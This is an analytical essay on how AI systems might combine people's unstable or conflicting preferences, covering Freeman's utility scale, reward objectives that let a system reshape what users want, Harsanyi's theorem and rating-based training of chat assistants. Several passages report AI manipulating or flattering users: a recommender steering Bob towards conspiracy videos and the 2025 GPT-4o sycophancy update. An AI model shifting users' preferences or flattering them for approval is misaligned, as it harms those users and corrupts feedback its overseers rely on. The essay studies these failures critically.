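Real-time reward closely resembles Heathwood's formula because both evaluate each moment by what the person wants at that moment. Heathwood offered his formula as an account of what is good for people, and it may be right about that. But a machine that can change people would have a reason to do so if the formula were its goal.

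Another of their examples shows initial reward failing in the opposite way. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he does nothing about it. If his assistant encourages him, he will become a poet and dislike the life, rating it −10 at every step. A system that follows his first evaluation will encourage him anyway and keep him a poet. Freeman's condition would prevent this, because Derek won't want the life once he has it.

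The condition also protects Bob, who doesn't want conspiracy theories at the start. Because it requires the person to agree now and on delivery, it avoids the worst results of initial and real-time reward. But an AI could still lead Bob to conspiracy theories gradually, starting with a documentary about a real cover-up. If each video makes him want the next one, he agrees before and after every step and still ends up watching videos he would have refused at the start.

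ParetoUD is Carroll and colleagues' own proposal. The letters UD stand for "unambiguously desirable", and a policy π has this property if every version of the person thinks it at least as good as doing nothing:

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for every θ she could have

where EU_θ is the expected total reward as that version would judge it, and π_noop is the policy of never acting. Among the policies that qualify, the system picks one that it can't improve for any version without making it worse for another. Bob's two versions disagree completely, so the system leaves him alone. This seems right for Bob, but a therapist who needed the advance approval of every person the patient might become could hardly say a word.

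Their examples are deliberately simple, and they prove that each objective can fail, but not how often it would. One of their observations applies more widely. The influence on Bob can seem welcome if we keep all the numbers in his example and change the story. For example, he might dislike classical music until he hears some, and then love it. The mathematics is the same in both stories, so we need something outside the model to judge whether the influence educated Bob or corrupted him.

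### Users who approve at the time

Chat assistants that learn from ratings are close to the final-reward objective, according to Carroll and colleagues, because people judge an answer after they have read it. A persuasive or flattering answer can therefore raise its own score. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model much more flattering. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them to act on impulse and reinforced negative emotions. The company began withdrawing it on 28 April.

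OpenAI's first explanation, quoted in a forum post titled *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), mentioned that its training used signals such as users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down. In this update, the company had given too much weight to short-term feedback and too little to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. A thumbs-up is good evidence of concurrence, since the user is looking at the answer and likes it. But the man who wanted to resign during an argument could give a thumbs-up to the letter ChatGPT drafted for him and regret by morning that he had sent it. The update was available too briefly to reveal whether it changed what people wanted in any lasting way. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week, so even a small effect would have reached many of them.

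Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude, looked for longer-lasting effects in real conversations. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) calls a conversation disempowering if it leads the user to false beliefs, to value judgements that are not her own, or to actions that don't fit her values. It distinguishes conversations that could have this effect from the smaller number that seem to have had it. The potential was highest in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, where about 8% had it, and minimal in software development, which made up about 40% of use. Rates also rose with what the paper calls amplifying factors, such as a user's emotional attachment to the assistant, though a correlation can't establish that attachment is the cause.

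Users rated conversations with this potential higher than ordinary ones. Ratings fell below the usual level when there were signs that a user had adopted the assistant's value judgements or acted on its advice against her own values. This suggests that some people notice when a conversation has led them astray, and that a system that asked for ratings later would catch some of its mistakes. But users who had adopted false beliefs and apparently acted on them still rated their conversations well. Freeman's condition protects these users least, because they still want what they got, and the conversation itself may be the reason. The figures include only people who chose to rate, and someone in distress may rate any sympathetic reply highly, so we can't conclude from the ratings alone that the assistant caused the approval.

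### Wanting it without the system's influence

The obvious repair is to require that the person would still want the thing even if the system had not influenced her. Freeman's condition then has three parts:

x ≻ₛ y, and x ≻ₜ y with the system's influence, and x ≻ₜ y without it

The racing films fail the third part, because without them the man would have lost interest in the car. Alice's guilt-free diet also fails it if she would otherwise have gone on worrying about her health. To apply this test, the designers need a baseline for how the person's preferences would have developed without the influence. Carroll and colleagues use the preferences the person would have had if the system had always done nothing, and call this the natural reward evolution. Two of the objectives in their table, natural shifts reward and constrained real-time reward, depend on this baseline.

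If the system does nothing, x may never arrive. Nobody can say whether Derek would still like being a poet "on delivery" in a world where he never becomes one, so the baseline has to be a world in which he becomes a poet some other way, perhaps with a friend's encouragement. The designers then have to separate the effect of x from the effect of whoever supplied it. This is fairly easy for a car, which a dealer could have sold him, but it may be impossible for a conversation, because most of what the person receives is the system's influence.

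Doing nothing is also a poor standard if the person's life was already going badly. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, accept it as a way to prevent manipulation, but argue that it fails where existing preferences reflect addiction, violence or discrimination. Left alone, a smoker will probably still want cigarettes next year. A system that helped him lose the craving would be changing his natural development, and under the third part of the condition it would have to disregard his new wish for a smoke-free house. The same problem arises for the woman who grew up where girls did not go to school. If the system opens a reading class and she finds she wants to attend, her wish depends on the system's influence, but few people would discount her wish for that reason.

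Kanwal and Tran therefore let the baseline vary with the setting. For an AI tutor, the comparison could be with a human tutor, who also changes what students want. They then limit the influence instead of forbidding it. If π is the system's policy and π₀ the baseline policy, the gap between the person's expected preferences under the two at time t is

Δ(t) = d(E[θₜ | π], E[θₜ | π₀])

where d is some measure of distance. The system must keep Δ(t) below a fixed limit at every step, and keep the sum of the gaps over the whole period within a budget B.

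A budget of this kind would stop a system from remaking someone quickly, but it limits how much a person changes, whatever the reason. An honest argument can move someone as far as flattery can, and would use up just as much of the budget. The formula also compares averages, so a system that was equally likely to push someone towards either of two opposite extremes would leave their expected preferences unchanged and would seem to have had no influence.

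Two of Kanwal and Tran's other requirements concern delivery. The first is that the person should endorse how things have gone at the end of the period. On its own, this has the same weakness as final reward, since the system may have shaped the person who gives the verdict, so it must be combined with the limit on influence. The second is that the system must not make people's factual beliefs less accurate where those beliefs affect what they want. This would apply directly to Claude users who came away with false beliefs and were pleased with the conversation. It doesn't require anyone to work out what people would otherwise have wanted, although someone must still judge which beliefs are false. Kanwal and Tran only sketch the proposal, and they leave the distance measure, the limits and the baseline for others to choose.

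Experiments can sometimes measure a baseline. Kanwal and Tran cite one from before the 2018 American elections, in which researchers randomly chose some Facebook users to deactivate their accounts. Those users followed the news less, became less politically polarised and reported greater well-being than the others. The comparison gives a group average, so it can't show what any one user would have wanted without Facebook. It also describes people who leave while their friends and relatives stay, not a world without Facebook. Freeman's system would serve everybody, so there would be no comparison group outside its influence.

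## What unstable preferences do to the average

Because Freeman's system would serve everybody, a mistake about one person can change what other people get. How far the effect spreads depends on how the system scales each person's utilities and whether it gives losses more weight than equal gains.

### Gains, losses and a shared network

Freeman's common scale, from 0 to 1023 in his example, measures how much each person gains or loses. When an action would help someone, the system multiplies her gain by a compassion coefficient. When it would harm her, the system multiplies her loss by a respect coefficient, which Freeman guessed should be about ten times larger. If Δᵢ is the change in person i's utility and the compassion coefficient is 1, she contributes

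Δᵢ if she gains, or 10 × Δᵢ if she loses

Suppose Ana shares a wireless network with two neighbours, who want it switched off after eight so that their children go to bed. Switching it off would give each neighbour 3 points. Ana would lose 1 point if the system counts her browsing as a preference, but gain 4 if it counts her browsing as a lapse, because being offline helps her write.

| How the system reads Ana's browsing | Change for Ana | Total with losses × 10 | Total with equal coefficients |
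|---|---|---|---|
| Preference | −1 | 3 + 3 − 10 = −4 | 3 + 3 − 1 = +5 |
| Lapse | +4 | 3 + 3 + 4 = +10 | 3 + 3 + 4 = +10 |

With equal coefficients, the system blocks the network under either reading of Ana's preferences, so its mistake about her does no harm. With Freeman's coefficients, the mistake leads the system to keep the network on, and the neighbours lose their quiet evenings too. The reading of Ana's preferences affects the decision only when the ratio between the coefficients is above 6.

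Freeman's system would usually give some probability to each reading. Let p be the probability it gives to a lapse. If the system weights each explanation's total by its probability, the expected total is 10p − 4(1 − p), and the block goes ahead once p is above 29%. If a programmer instead has it average Ana's gain and loss first and apply the coefficients afterwards, the block goes ahead once p is above 8%. When p is between 8% and 29%, the order of these steps determines whether Ana has a network in the evening.

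Joshua Fox, another member of the SL4 list, asked why Freeman needed two coefficients. Freeman answered that with equal ones the machine would behave like Robin Hood, taking money or even internal organs from one person whenever somebody else needed them slightly more. People who enjoyed a higher status than their neighbours would want to get rid of the machine. If the respect coefficient were far too large, the machine would do almost nothing, since nearly every action harms someone a little. Freeman gave the example of his own breathing, which uses oxygen that others could have had.

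Freeman wanted the required ratio of help to harm to be as high as possible while the machine still tried to prevent most violent crime. Stopping an attack helps the victim and harms the attacker, so at a ratio of 10 the machine steps in only if the victim would lose more than ten times what the attacker would gain. Freeman suggested finding the right number by showing the machine videos of violent crimes and comparing its estimates of the victim's loss and the attacker's gain. Those estimates depend on how the machine interprets akrasia, which is acting against one's own judgment. A man who hits someone in a rage may think even then that he shouldn't. If the machine treats his rage as a lapse, stopping him helps him as well, so his crime gives no reason to keep the ratio low.

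Heavier weights on losses also favour whatever people already have. If the network were initially off, and the system read Ana's browsing as a preference, switching it on would give her 1 point and take 30 from each neighbour after weighting. So on that reading, the system leaves the network in whichever state it started. This fits Freeman's aim of leaving the vast majority of people no worse off. But for someone with Ana's difficulty, the system protects the temptations around her when it starts up ten times as strongly as it protects her plans.

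### One scale for everyone

All of these sums assume that a point means the same thing for Ana as for her neighbours. Wei Dai's observation that the unit of utility is arbitrary also counts against this assumption, because it leaves no obvious way to average different people's utilities. Freeman replied that the arithmetic is clear once everyone's utilities are on his bounded scale, and asked for better ideas.

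His reply shows that the machine can add the numbers up. It doesn't show that a point on one person's scale matters as much as a point on another's. If we stretch everyone's utilities to fill the scale, the rule is called range normalisation:

scaled u(x) = (u(x) − u(worst)) / (u(best) − u(worst))

where the result runs from 0 to 1, and multiplying it by 1023 gives Freeman's scale. Range normalisation has a real advantage. It prevents a person who cares intensely about everything from taking everything, because somebody who puts one want near the top of the scale has less room to separate the others.

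The same feature lets one extreme want shrink the rest. Suppose each of Ana's two neighbours has a strongest want worth 100 points and values a quiet evening at 3. Then both start to want a rare piano ten times as much as anything they wanted before. When the system rescales their utilities to fit the old range, the quiet evening falls from 3 points to 0.3, though they want it as much as ever. The block now gives them 0.6 points between them, so if the system counts Ana's browsing as a preference, her 1 point outweighs theirs even with equal coefficients. If the craze passes in a week, the decision changes back.

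An extreme outcome can affect the rest of a person's scale even if it is unlikely. Somebody who believes in Heaven and Hell may put them at the two ends of her scale, which leaves only a few points for everything that happens on earth. Freeman admitted that the result is hard to predict if Heaven and Hell enter into a decision about buying apples. Peter was not troubled by this, because people reason badly about very small probabilities, and he thought they were more likely than the machine to misjudge such cases. He may be right about the probabilities, but a small chance of reaching Heaven or Hell doesn't change their place on the scale, so the believer's preferences about apples would still count for less than an atheist's.

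A designer could divide each person's utilities by their typical spread instead of their full range, so that one extreme outcome matters less. The designer would then have to decide which outcomes to include when measuring the spread. Counting only outcomes the system can bring about would exclude Heaven, but a person's influence would change whenever the system gained a new ability.

In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2015) proposes a scheme much like Freeman's. The system uses a model of each person to rate possible futures from 0 to 1, then averages the ratings. Hibbard concedes that adding such numbers has no rigorous basis, but argues that a powerful system that couldn't combine people's values would make one person a dictator. He compares the common scale to "one person, one vote". He also expects averaging to filter out inconsistencies in how individuals assign values.

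Some inconsistencies cancel out in the average. If 10,000 people make independent random errors of about the same size, the error in their average is about a hundredth as large as one person's. Present bias doesn't cancel, because it pushes nearly everyone in the same direction. If the system overvalues everyone's browsing by 1 point, the average is also 1 point too high, however many people it covers. Even when errors do cancel, the system can still be wrong about an individual, which matters whenever it acts on something that affects only that person.

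Hibbard later adjusted the average so that raising a low rating counts for more than raising a high one. Taking the square root of each rating has this effect. Moving someone from 0.01 to 0.04 adds 0.1 to the total, while moving someone from 0.81 to 0.84 adds less than 0.02. He decided against considering only the lowest rating, partly because some people may be inconsolably dissatisfied, like the person who will want to be single if she marries and married if she doesn't. The adjustment makes it more important to infer people's satisfaction correctly. If a system mistakes Ana's hours of video for a sign of contentment, it will rate her near the top of the scale and almost stop trying to help her.

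### Harsanyi's theorem

The best-known argument for adding utilities comes from John Harsanyi, who proved in 1955 that a weighted sum follows from two premises. The first is that each person's ranking and the ranking used for society both meet the conditions of expected utility theory. The second, a unanimity principle, is that if one prospect is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for someone, it is better overall.

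Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, explain the proof by dividing fruit between two people. The same steps work with other goods. Suppose Ana might get a quiet room, worth a to her, and Ben might get a bicycle, worth b to him, each on a scale from 0 for the person's worst outcome to 1 for the best. Let x be the value to society of giving them both. Now compare two ways of tossing a coin:

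- On heads both get what they want, and on tails both get their worst outcome.
- On heads only Ana gets what she wants, and on tails only Ben does, while the other gets the worst outcome.

Ana has a 50% chance of the room either way, and Ben has a 50% chance of the bicycle, so by unanimity the two gambles are equally good. The first is worth ½x. In the second, the room alone is worth a multiplied by some weight v, and the bicycle alone is worth b multiplied by some weight w, so the gamble is worth ½va + ½wb. Therefore

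x = va + wb

The weight v is the value to society of Ana getting her best outcome while Ben gets his worst, and w is the reverse. The theorem guarantees that such weights exist but doesn't determine their values. Freeman's common scale is one way to choose them, and it needs a separate defence. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk also discuss what the philosopher John Broome calls the standard objection, that the numbers may be unrelated to how well off people are.

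Freeman's own rule doesn't fit the theorem, because it weights losses ten times as heavily as gains. Suppose a coin toss would give everyone either 3 points or −1. Everyone wants the toss, because their expected gain is 1 point. If the system weights each outcome separately, it values the toss at ½ × 3 − ½ × 10 = −3.5 per person and refuses it. If it weights each person's expected gain instead, it breaks the theorem's other premise. An action that gives Ana 2 points and takes 1 from Ben scores 2 − 10 = −8, and so does the reverse. A coin toss between the two actions gives each of them an expected half point, so it scores +1. But in expected utility theory, a gamble can't be better than both of its possible results.

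*Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, a post about AI designed to serve humanity, concludes from the proof that people who dislike adding utilities should learn to accept it, because any other rule can lead the AI to a choice that is bad for every member of the population. A commenter replied with a case much like Ana and Ben's, in which one agent wants the universe turned into paperclips, another wants staples, and each has a 30% chance of winning without the AI. An AI that must leave neither worse off has to prefer a coin toss to giving either of them a certain victory. Many people would also choose the coin toss because it is fair, so the premise may be at fault rather than Freeman's concern for losses. Another commenter pointed out that a guarantee against being made worse off would protect a kidnapper from losing his captive.

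An earlier step in the argument assumes that a utility function can represent each person's preferences, which is false for an inconsistent person. If the system combines Ana's noon and evening rankings into one list, her preferences run in a circle. No utility function represents them, so the system has no number to multiply by her weight. The unanimity principle also fails to apply, because at noon Ana and her neighbours all want the network blocked in the evening, but by eight o'clock they no longer agree.

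The post assumes fixed people with fixed preferences, which its author stated only after a commenter pointed it out. Commenters also noted that real people don't meet the conditions of expected utility theory. The reply was that one must either model people as having consistent preferences that don't fully determine what they do, or first work out what they would want if they were consistent. Each option uses one of the methods for finding a "real" preference, and the theorem doesn't help one choose between them.

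Nascimento (2025), in *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation*, shows that the theorem is robust to a different kind of imperfection. If society follows unanimous preferences only approximately, its utility function differs from a weighted sum by at most half the allowed departure from unanimity. This is reassuring about a system that computes imprecisely, but the result still requires every person to have a utility function.

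### Keeping more than one utility function

*Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem with Incomplete Preferences*, by Danan, Gajdos and Tallon, extends the theorem to people who can't rank every pair of options. It represents each person by a set of utility functions. A person ranks one option at least as high as another only if every function in their set does, and leaves the two unranked if the functions disagree. Society also has a set of utility functions. If society respects unanimity, each function in its set is a weighted sum of functions, one from each person's set.

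This leaves society free to ignore some of what people think. For example, it could keep only the sums that use Ana's evening ranking. Kurata and Nakamura (2026), in *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk*, add a principle that prevents this. Suppose some people think policy A is better than policy B and the rest can't compare them. Ordinary unanimity doesn't apply, but under the new principle society shouldn't judge B to be at least as good as A, because nobody does. They prove that society's set must then include every combination of people's utility functions, provided there is at least one pair of outcomes that every function ranks the same way.

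We can apply this to the network by giving Ana two utility functions, one on which the block is worth 4 to her and one on which it is worth −1. With equal weights, the totals are 10 and 5. Both are positive, so the system can block the network without deciding which function reflects her real preferences. If the neighbours gained only 0.3 each, the totals would be 4.6 and −0.4, and the system would have to reserve judgement and perhaps ask her.

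The method is attractive because it separates the decisions that depend on Ana's conflict from those that don't. But it treats her as undecided, which isn't quite right, because she has definite and opposite opinions at noon and at eight. Like Bernheim and Rangel's rule, it also gives the least guidance about the people who need it most. In a large population, where nearly everyone is in conflict about something, the system could give no guidance on many decisions.

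### Leaving unstable preferences out, or counting them less

Freeman's requirement that preferences be stable suggests a simpler treatment, leaving out any preference that fails a stability test. A milder version keeps every preference but multiplies it by its stability, the share of occasions on which the person gives her usual answer.

Suppose five neighbours are deciding whether a shared plot should become a car park or a garden. Two always prefer the car park by 2 points. The other three see merit in both options. Each of these three prefers the garden by 6 points on 60% of days and the car park by 4 points on the other 40%, so on average each prefers the garden by 2 points.

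| What the system does with unstable preferences | For the car park | For the garden |
|---|---|---|
| Counts them in full | 4 | 6 |
| Multiplies them by their stability | 4 | 3.6 |
| Leaves out those below 80% | 4 | 0 |

Both corrections give the plot to the people who never change their minds. Down-weighting still leaves undecided people some influence, so the garden would have won by 4.8 to 4 if there had been four undecided neighbours. Under exclusion, the car park would win even against a hundred undecided people.

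People's preferences may be settled because they have thought a question through, because they are dogmatic, or because they have stopped hoping for anything better. Ben's wish to see his neighbour humiliated is as settled as any. Some undecided people are still learning about the question. If undecided people knew how the system worked, they would have a reason to claim more certainty than they feel.

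Down-weighting unstable preferences can also penalise mild ones twice. In the kidney experiments, people's answers tended to vary most when the choice was close. A mild preference already adds little to the sum, so if the system also multiplies it by a low stability score, it treats the preference as milder than it is. Down-weighting makes more sense when a strong preference comes and goes, like the undecided neighbours' wish for a garden, but the neighbours' answers alone may not show whether their preference was weak or changeable.

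Excluding Ana's unstable preferences leaves open whether to rescale the rest. Without rescaling, she has less influence than her neighbours over what happens. If the system stretches her remaining preferences to fill the scale again, each counts for more than before, so having unstable preferences about her own affairs gives her more influence over her neighbours' affairs.

Neither correction helps much in Ana's case. Her day-ahead choices are 88% stable and her evening choices 73%, so multiplying by stability shifts the balance only slightly towards writing. The more important question is how a system should combine two fairly steady preferences held by the same person.

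### Averaging within one person

If the system treats noon-Ana and evening-Ana as two members of the population and gives each of them a full scale, Ana counts twice as much as each of her neighbours. In general, people with one inner conflict would have twice as much say as people with none.

Separate scales also exaggerate narrow wants. Noon-Ana cares about her thesis, her friends and her health, and spreads her 1,023 points over all of them. If Evening-Ana is only the pull towards the next video, her single want takes up the whole scale. She would lose all 1,023 points if the network were blocked, while each neighbour would gain 3. To avoid this, the system should first combine Ana's preferences, with weights that add up to 1, and then scale the result once.

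If the noon preference has weight α, the block is worth

4α − 1 × (1 − α) = 5α − 1

to her, so it helps her on balance if α is more than one fifth. The formula is the same as for a system that is unsure whether her browsing is a lapse, with α in place of p, but the two letters stand for different things. More evidence could tell the system whether Ana still thinks, while she browses, that she ought to be writing. No evidence of that kind would tell it how much weight each of her preferences should have.

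The philosopher Richard Pettigrew defends averaging of this kind in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019). He argues that a person whose values change over her life should decide by a weighted average of what her past, present and future selves value. Part of his argument, which resembles Harsanyi's theorem, is that other ways of combining these values can lead her to choose an option that all her selves consider worse than another. He gives people considerable freedom to set the weights, but thinks past selves deserve some weight if the person now benefits from their sacrifices. For example, if Ana turned down a well-paid job to start her thesis and now enjoys the life that choice made possible, the values she held then should still count.

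This conflicts with Freeman's condition that a person must still want what she gets. The man who wanted a sports car for two decades has many past selves in favour of it. Under Pettigrew's average they could outweigh his present indifference if they were given enough weight, whereas Freeman's condition gives them none. Pettigrew's average handles long commitments better, such as that of the husband who wants to look after his wife whether or not he will feel like it later. Future selves are more of a problem than past ones when a machine can influence them, because it could raise the average by changing what they will value.

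Pettigrew was writing about changes over years, and his proposal is harder to apply when a person changes every evening. If each self's weight is proportional to how long she lasts, five minutes of planning and three hours of browsing make α about 3%. The block then counts as a loss to Ana, and with Freeman's coefficients the network stays on. If the two selves have equal weight, α is 50% and the network goes off. Equal weighting is no more objective than weighting by time, because we choose how many selves to divide a day into.

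### Armstrong's synthesis

Stuart Armstrong, who helped prove that behaviour alone can't reveal preferences, has proposed building each person's utility function from partial preferences. He explained the plan in a Future of Life Institute podcast interview, *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019). A partial preference is a preference between outcomes in a small mental model that leaves out the rest of the world. For example, someone planning a trip to the cinema may prefer to go with a friend, and almost nothing else in the universe affects that preference.

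Armstrong looks for these preferences in how people picture outcomes and label them good or bad, rather than in what they do or say. He thinks people who lie in politics or in court usually know they are lying, because their words differ from their internal picture. This approach works for akrasia in the strict sense. If Ana still pictures a finished page as the better result while she watches a video at eight in the evening, the system would record a preference for writing. But if she changes her mind every night, the recorded preference depends on when the system measures it.

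By default, the system then adds up preferences about the world, on the grounds that a person's wants are rarely exact opposites and that a sum will usually find a compromise. For example, Ana might watch one video for every page she writes. The system is more cautious when it combines preferences about what sort of person to be, so that none of them loses too much. Meta-preferences, which are preferences about one's own preferences, can override these defaults. Suppose Ana's desire to watch videos has a weight of 5 and her desire to write has a weight of 4. By default, watching videos wins. If she also wants not to be someone whom an app controls, and this halves the weight of her desire to watch videos to 2.5, writing wins.

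Armstrong wants the process to produce a utility function because it should be stable. He argues that people and machines with inconsistent preferences needlessly lose things they value, so pressure towards consistency will grow as people learn to alter their own minds. He thinks a deliberate synthesis is safer than uncontrolled drift. Yet he rejects refining someone's preferences until they all endorse one another, since a person with very simple preferences, or one who cares about nothing, would easily meet that standard. He prefers a messy result that keeps most of what the person values.

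He considers contradictions and changes of mind relatively easy to handle. The harder problem is that people have no preferences about situations they have never considered. For example, when an elected leader starts to act like a dictator, the situation partly fits the idea of a tyranny that people should resist and partly that of a bad government that they should vote out. Asking people about such a case may produce an answer that didn't exist before. He would therefore avoid futures in which our moral categories break down.

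*Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* accepts Armstrong's aim but doubts his method, because his plan is largely a list of hand-designed parts. In image recognition, researchers spent years designing features by hand, but large models with more computing power and few hand-designed parts then did better. The post also objects to relying on meta-preferences, because people often say things about how to reason that would be disastrous if a machine carried them out. For example, Ana might sincerely tell the system always to follow her principles over her feelings, without having thought about a day when helping a friend matters more than working on the thesis.

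A commenter suggested that the machine could find every reasonable way of generalising from what people have told it, and ask them only about cases where these generalisations differ. This would use far less hand-built structure. The post's author answered that people can't reliably explain their values through text, especially about remote situations, where they may say something foolish to protect their self-image. The commenter's method seems poorly suited to questions about the distant future. It seems well suited to Ana's evenings, which she knows well, though the machine would still have to choose when to ask her.

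### The average inside chat assistants

Developers who train chat assistants on pooled ratings already average people's preferences, usually without choosing a rule for doing it. They commonly use the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each answer a single score r:

P(a rater prefers answer y to answer z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(y) − r(z))))

This is the noisy-choice formula used earlier for Ana, now applied to a whole crowd as if it were one person. When two groups of raters disagree, the model treats their disagreement as noise.

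Siththaranjan and colleagues showed in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) that such a score ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule in which each voter gives an option one point for every other option she ranks below it. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) likewise states that one answer gets a higher score than another exactly when its Borda score is higher. In practice the match is approximate, because developers have only a sparse sample of comparisons and the model has to generalise from them.

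Suppose 55% of raters like a blunt answer best, a balanced one second and a cautious one least. The other 45% prefer the balanced answer, then the cautious one, then the blunt one. Every rater's utilities run from 0 to 1.

| Answer | Rank for 55% | Rank for 45% | Borda points per rater | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt | First (1) | Third (0) | 1.10 | 0.55 |
| Balanced | Second (0.1) | First (1) | 1.45 | 0.51 |
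| Cautious | Third (0) | Second (0.5) | 0.45 | 0.23 |

The balanced answer gets the highest score, although a majority prefers the blunt one, which also has the higher average utility. This happens because the options include the cautious answer, which nobody ranks first. Without it, the blunt answer would win by 55% to 45%. So the scores depend partly on which other answers the developers included, and they don't reproduce Freeman's average even when every rater answers perfectly. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* describes the effect as favouring compromises that no group strongly objects to over answers that divide people. That may be a reasonable policy for an assistant with a very wide public, but a company should adopt it knowingly. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) calls this kind of training implicit voting and says it inherits the known faults of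 the Borda count, including its failure to respond to majorities.

The hidden differences in such data can lie within one person as well as between people. If Ana rates ten answers in the evening, when she is tired, for every one she rates at noon, the score gives her evening preferences ten times the weight. Forced choices create another ambiguity. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) asks what a pooled score measures when several answers to the same question are acceptable. A rater who likes two answers equally still has to pick one, and if she picks the other next time, her indifference looks just like a change of mind.

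Response times might help to separate the two. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) uses a model from psychology in which a person gathers noisy evidence about the options until the evidence for one reaches a threshold. Stronger preferences reach it faster, so response time shows how much the rater cares, which the choice alone doesn't. Under the paper's assumptions, this is enough to recover the average preference of anonymous raters who want different things. That would bring pooled ratings closer to the average Freeman wanted. But Ana is quick to press play in the evening, and a system that took her speed for strength of preference would give her lapses extra weight.

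### Doing without a single average

Gârbacea (2026) argues in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* that the average user doesn't correspond to any particular person. If 60% of raters like direct answers and 40% like careful qualifications, a model trained on everyone's ratings will be direct with everyone. A personalised model could give each group what it prefers. Gârbacea reports that on one benchmark, personalised models did 15% to 30% better than models without personalisation. When only one person will read an answer, averaging is often unnecessary.

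One version learns a small set of shared scoring functions and describes each person by how much weight she gives to each of them:

Rₙ = wₙ₁v₁ + wₙ₂v₂ + … + wₙₖvₖ

where Rₙ is the score for person n, the v's are the shared functions and the w's are her weights. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) builds such personal models and then combines them by an explicit voting rule where one decision has to cover everybody. No voting rule has every desirable property, so somebody still has to pick one, but critics can at least see which rule it is.

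Personalisation removes Ana's conflict with other people but not her conflict with herself. A personal model trained on her evenings will learn to supply videos very well, and it will no longer be limited by an average over other people. Gârbacea answers the objection that preferences are too unstable to learn from by separating stable preferences from variable ones. Taste in style and level of expertise are fairly stable, while urgency and appetite for risk rightly vary with the situation, so a model should adapt to the two kinds at different speeds. The distinction works for these examples, but Ana's browsing is long-lasting and also varies with the hour, so it is unclear which speed would suit it.

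Gârbacea also accepts that a model that knows someone well could manipulate her, or serve her present wants so comfortably that she never develops new ones. The proposed remedy is to let tone and detail vary from user to user while keeping accuracy and the prevention of harm to others the same for everyone. This works better than lowering Ben's weight in the average when he wishes to see his neighbour humiliated, because the system can refuse that request and still serve his others. It doesn't help with the shared network, which is either on or off for the whole building. As Freeman insisted, a system that serves many people will keep facing such choices.

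*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan et al., 2024) argues that a preference ranking loses much of what people's values mean to them, that some values can't be measured on a single scale, and that a person or machine can fail to maximise expected utility without being irrational. The paper proposes that an AI system should instead follow standards suited to its social role, such as that of an assistant, and that the people it affects should negotiate and agree on those standards.

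Ana and her neighbours could agree that the network goes off at eight on weekdays and that anyone may switch it back on twice a month. They wouldn't have to compare their utilities or settle what Ana really wants. The rule would also give Ana a commitment she helped make, which no average can do. Her neighbours could hold her to it, and she could ask them to change it.

When people settle standards by agreement, those with more power or patience may get better terms, and a group that can't agree needs a fallback, such as a vote, which brings aggregation back. The result can also depend on when they meet. Ana will probably support the block if the neighbours meet at noon, but she may vote to keep the network on if they meet at nine in the evening. Most groups make their rules at a calm hour and apply them later, so a system that follows agreed standards will tend to favour what people want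 when they plan. A person who plans badly, or whose plans mostly reflect what her neighbours expect of her, would have to reopen the agreement to get anything else.
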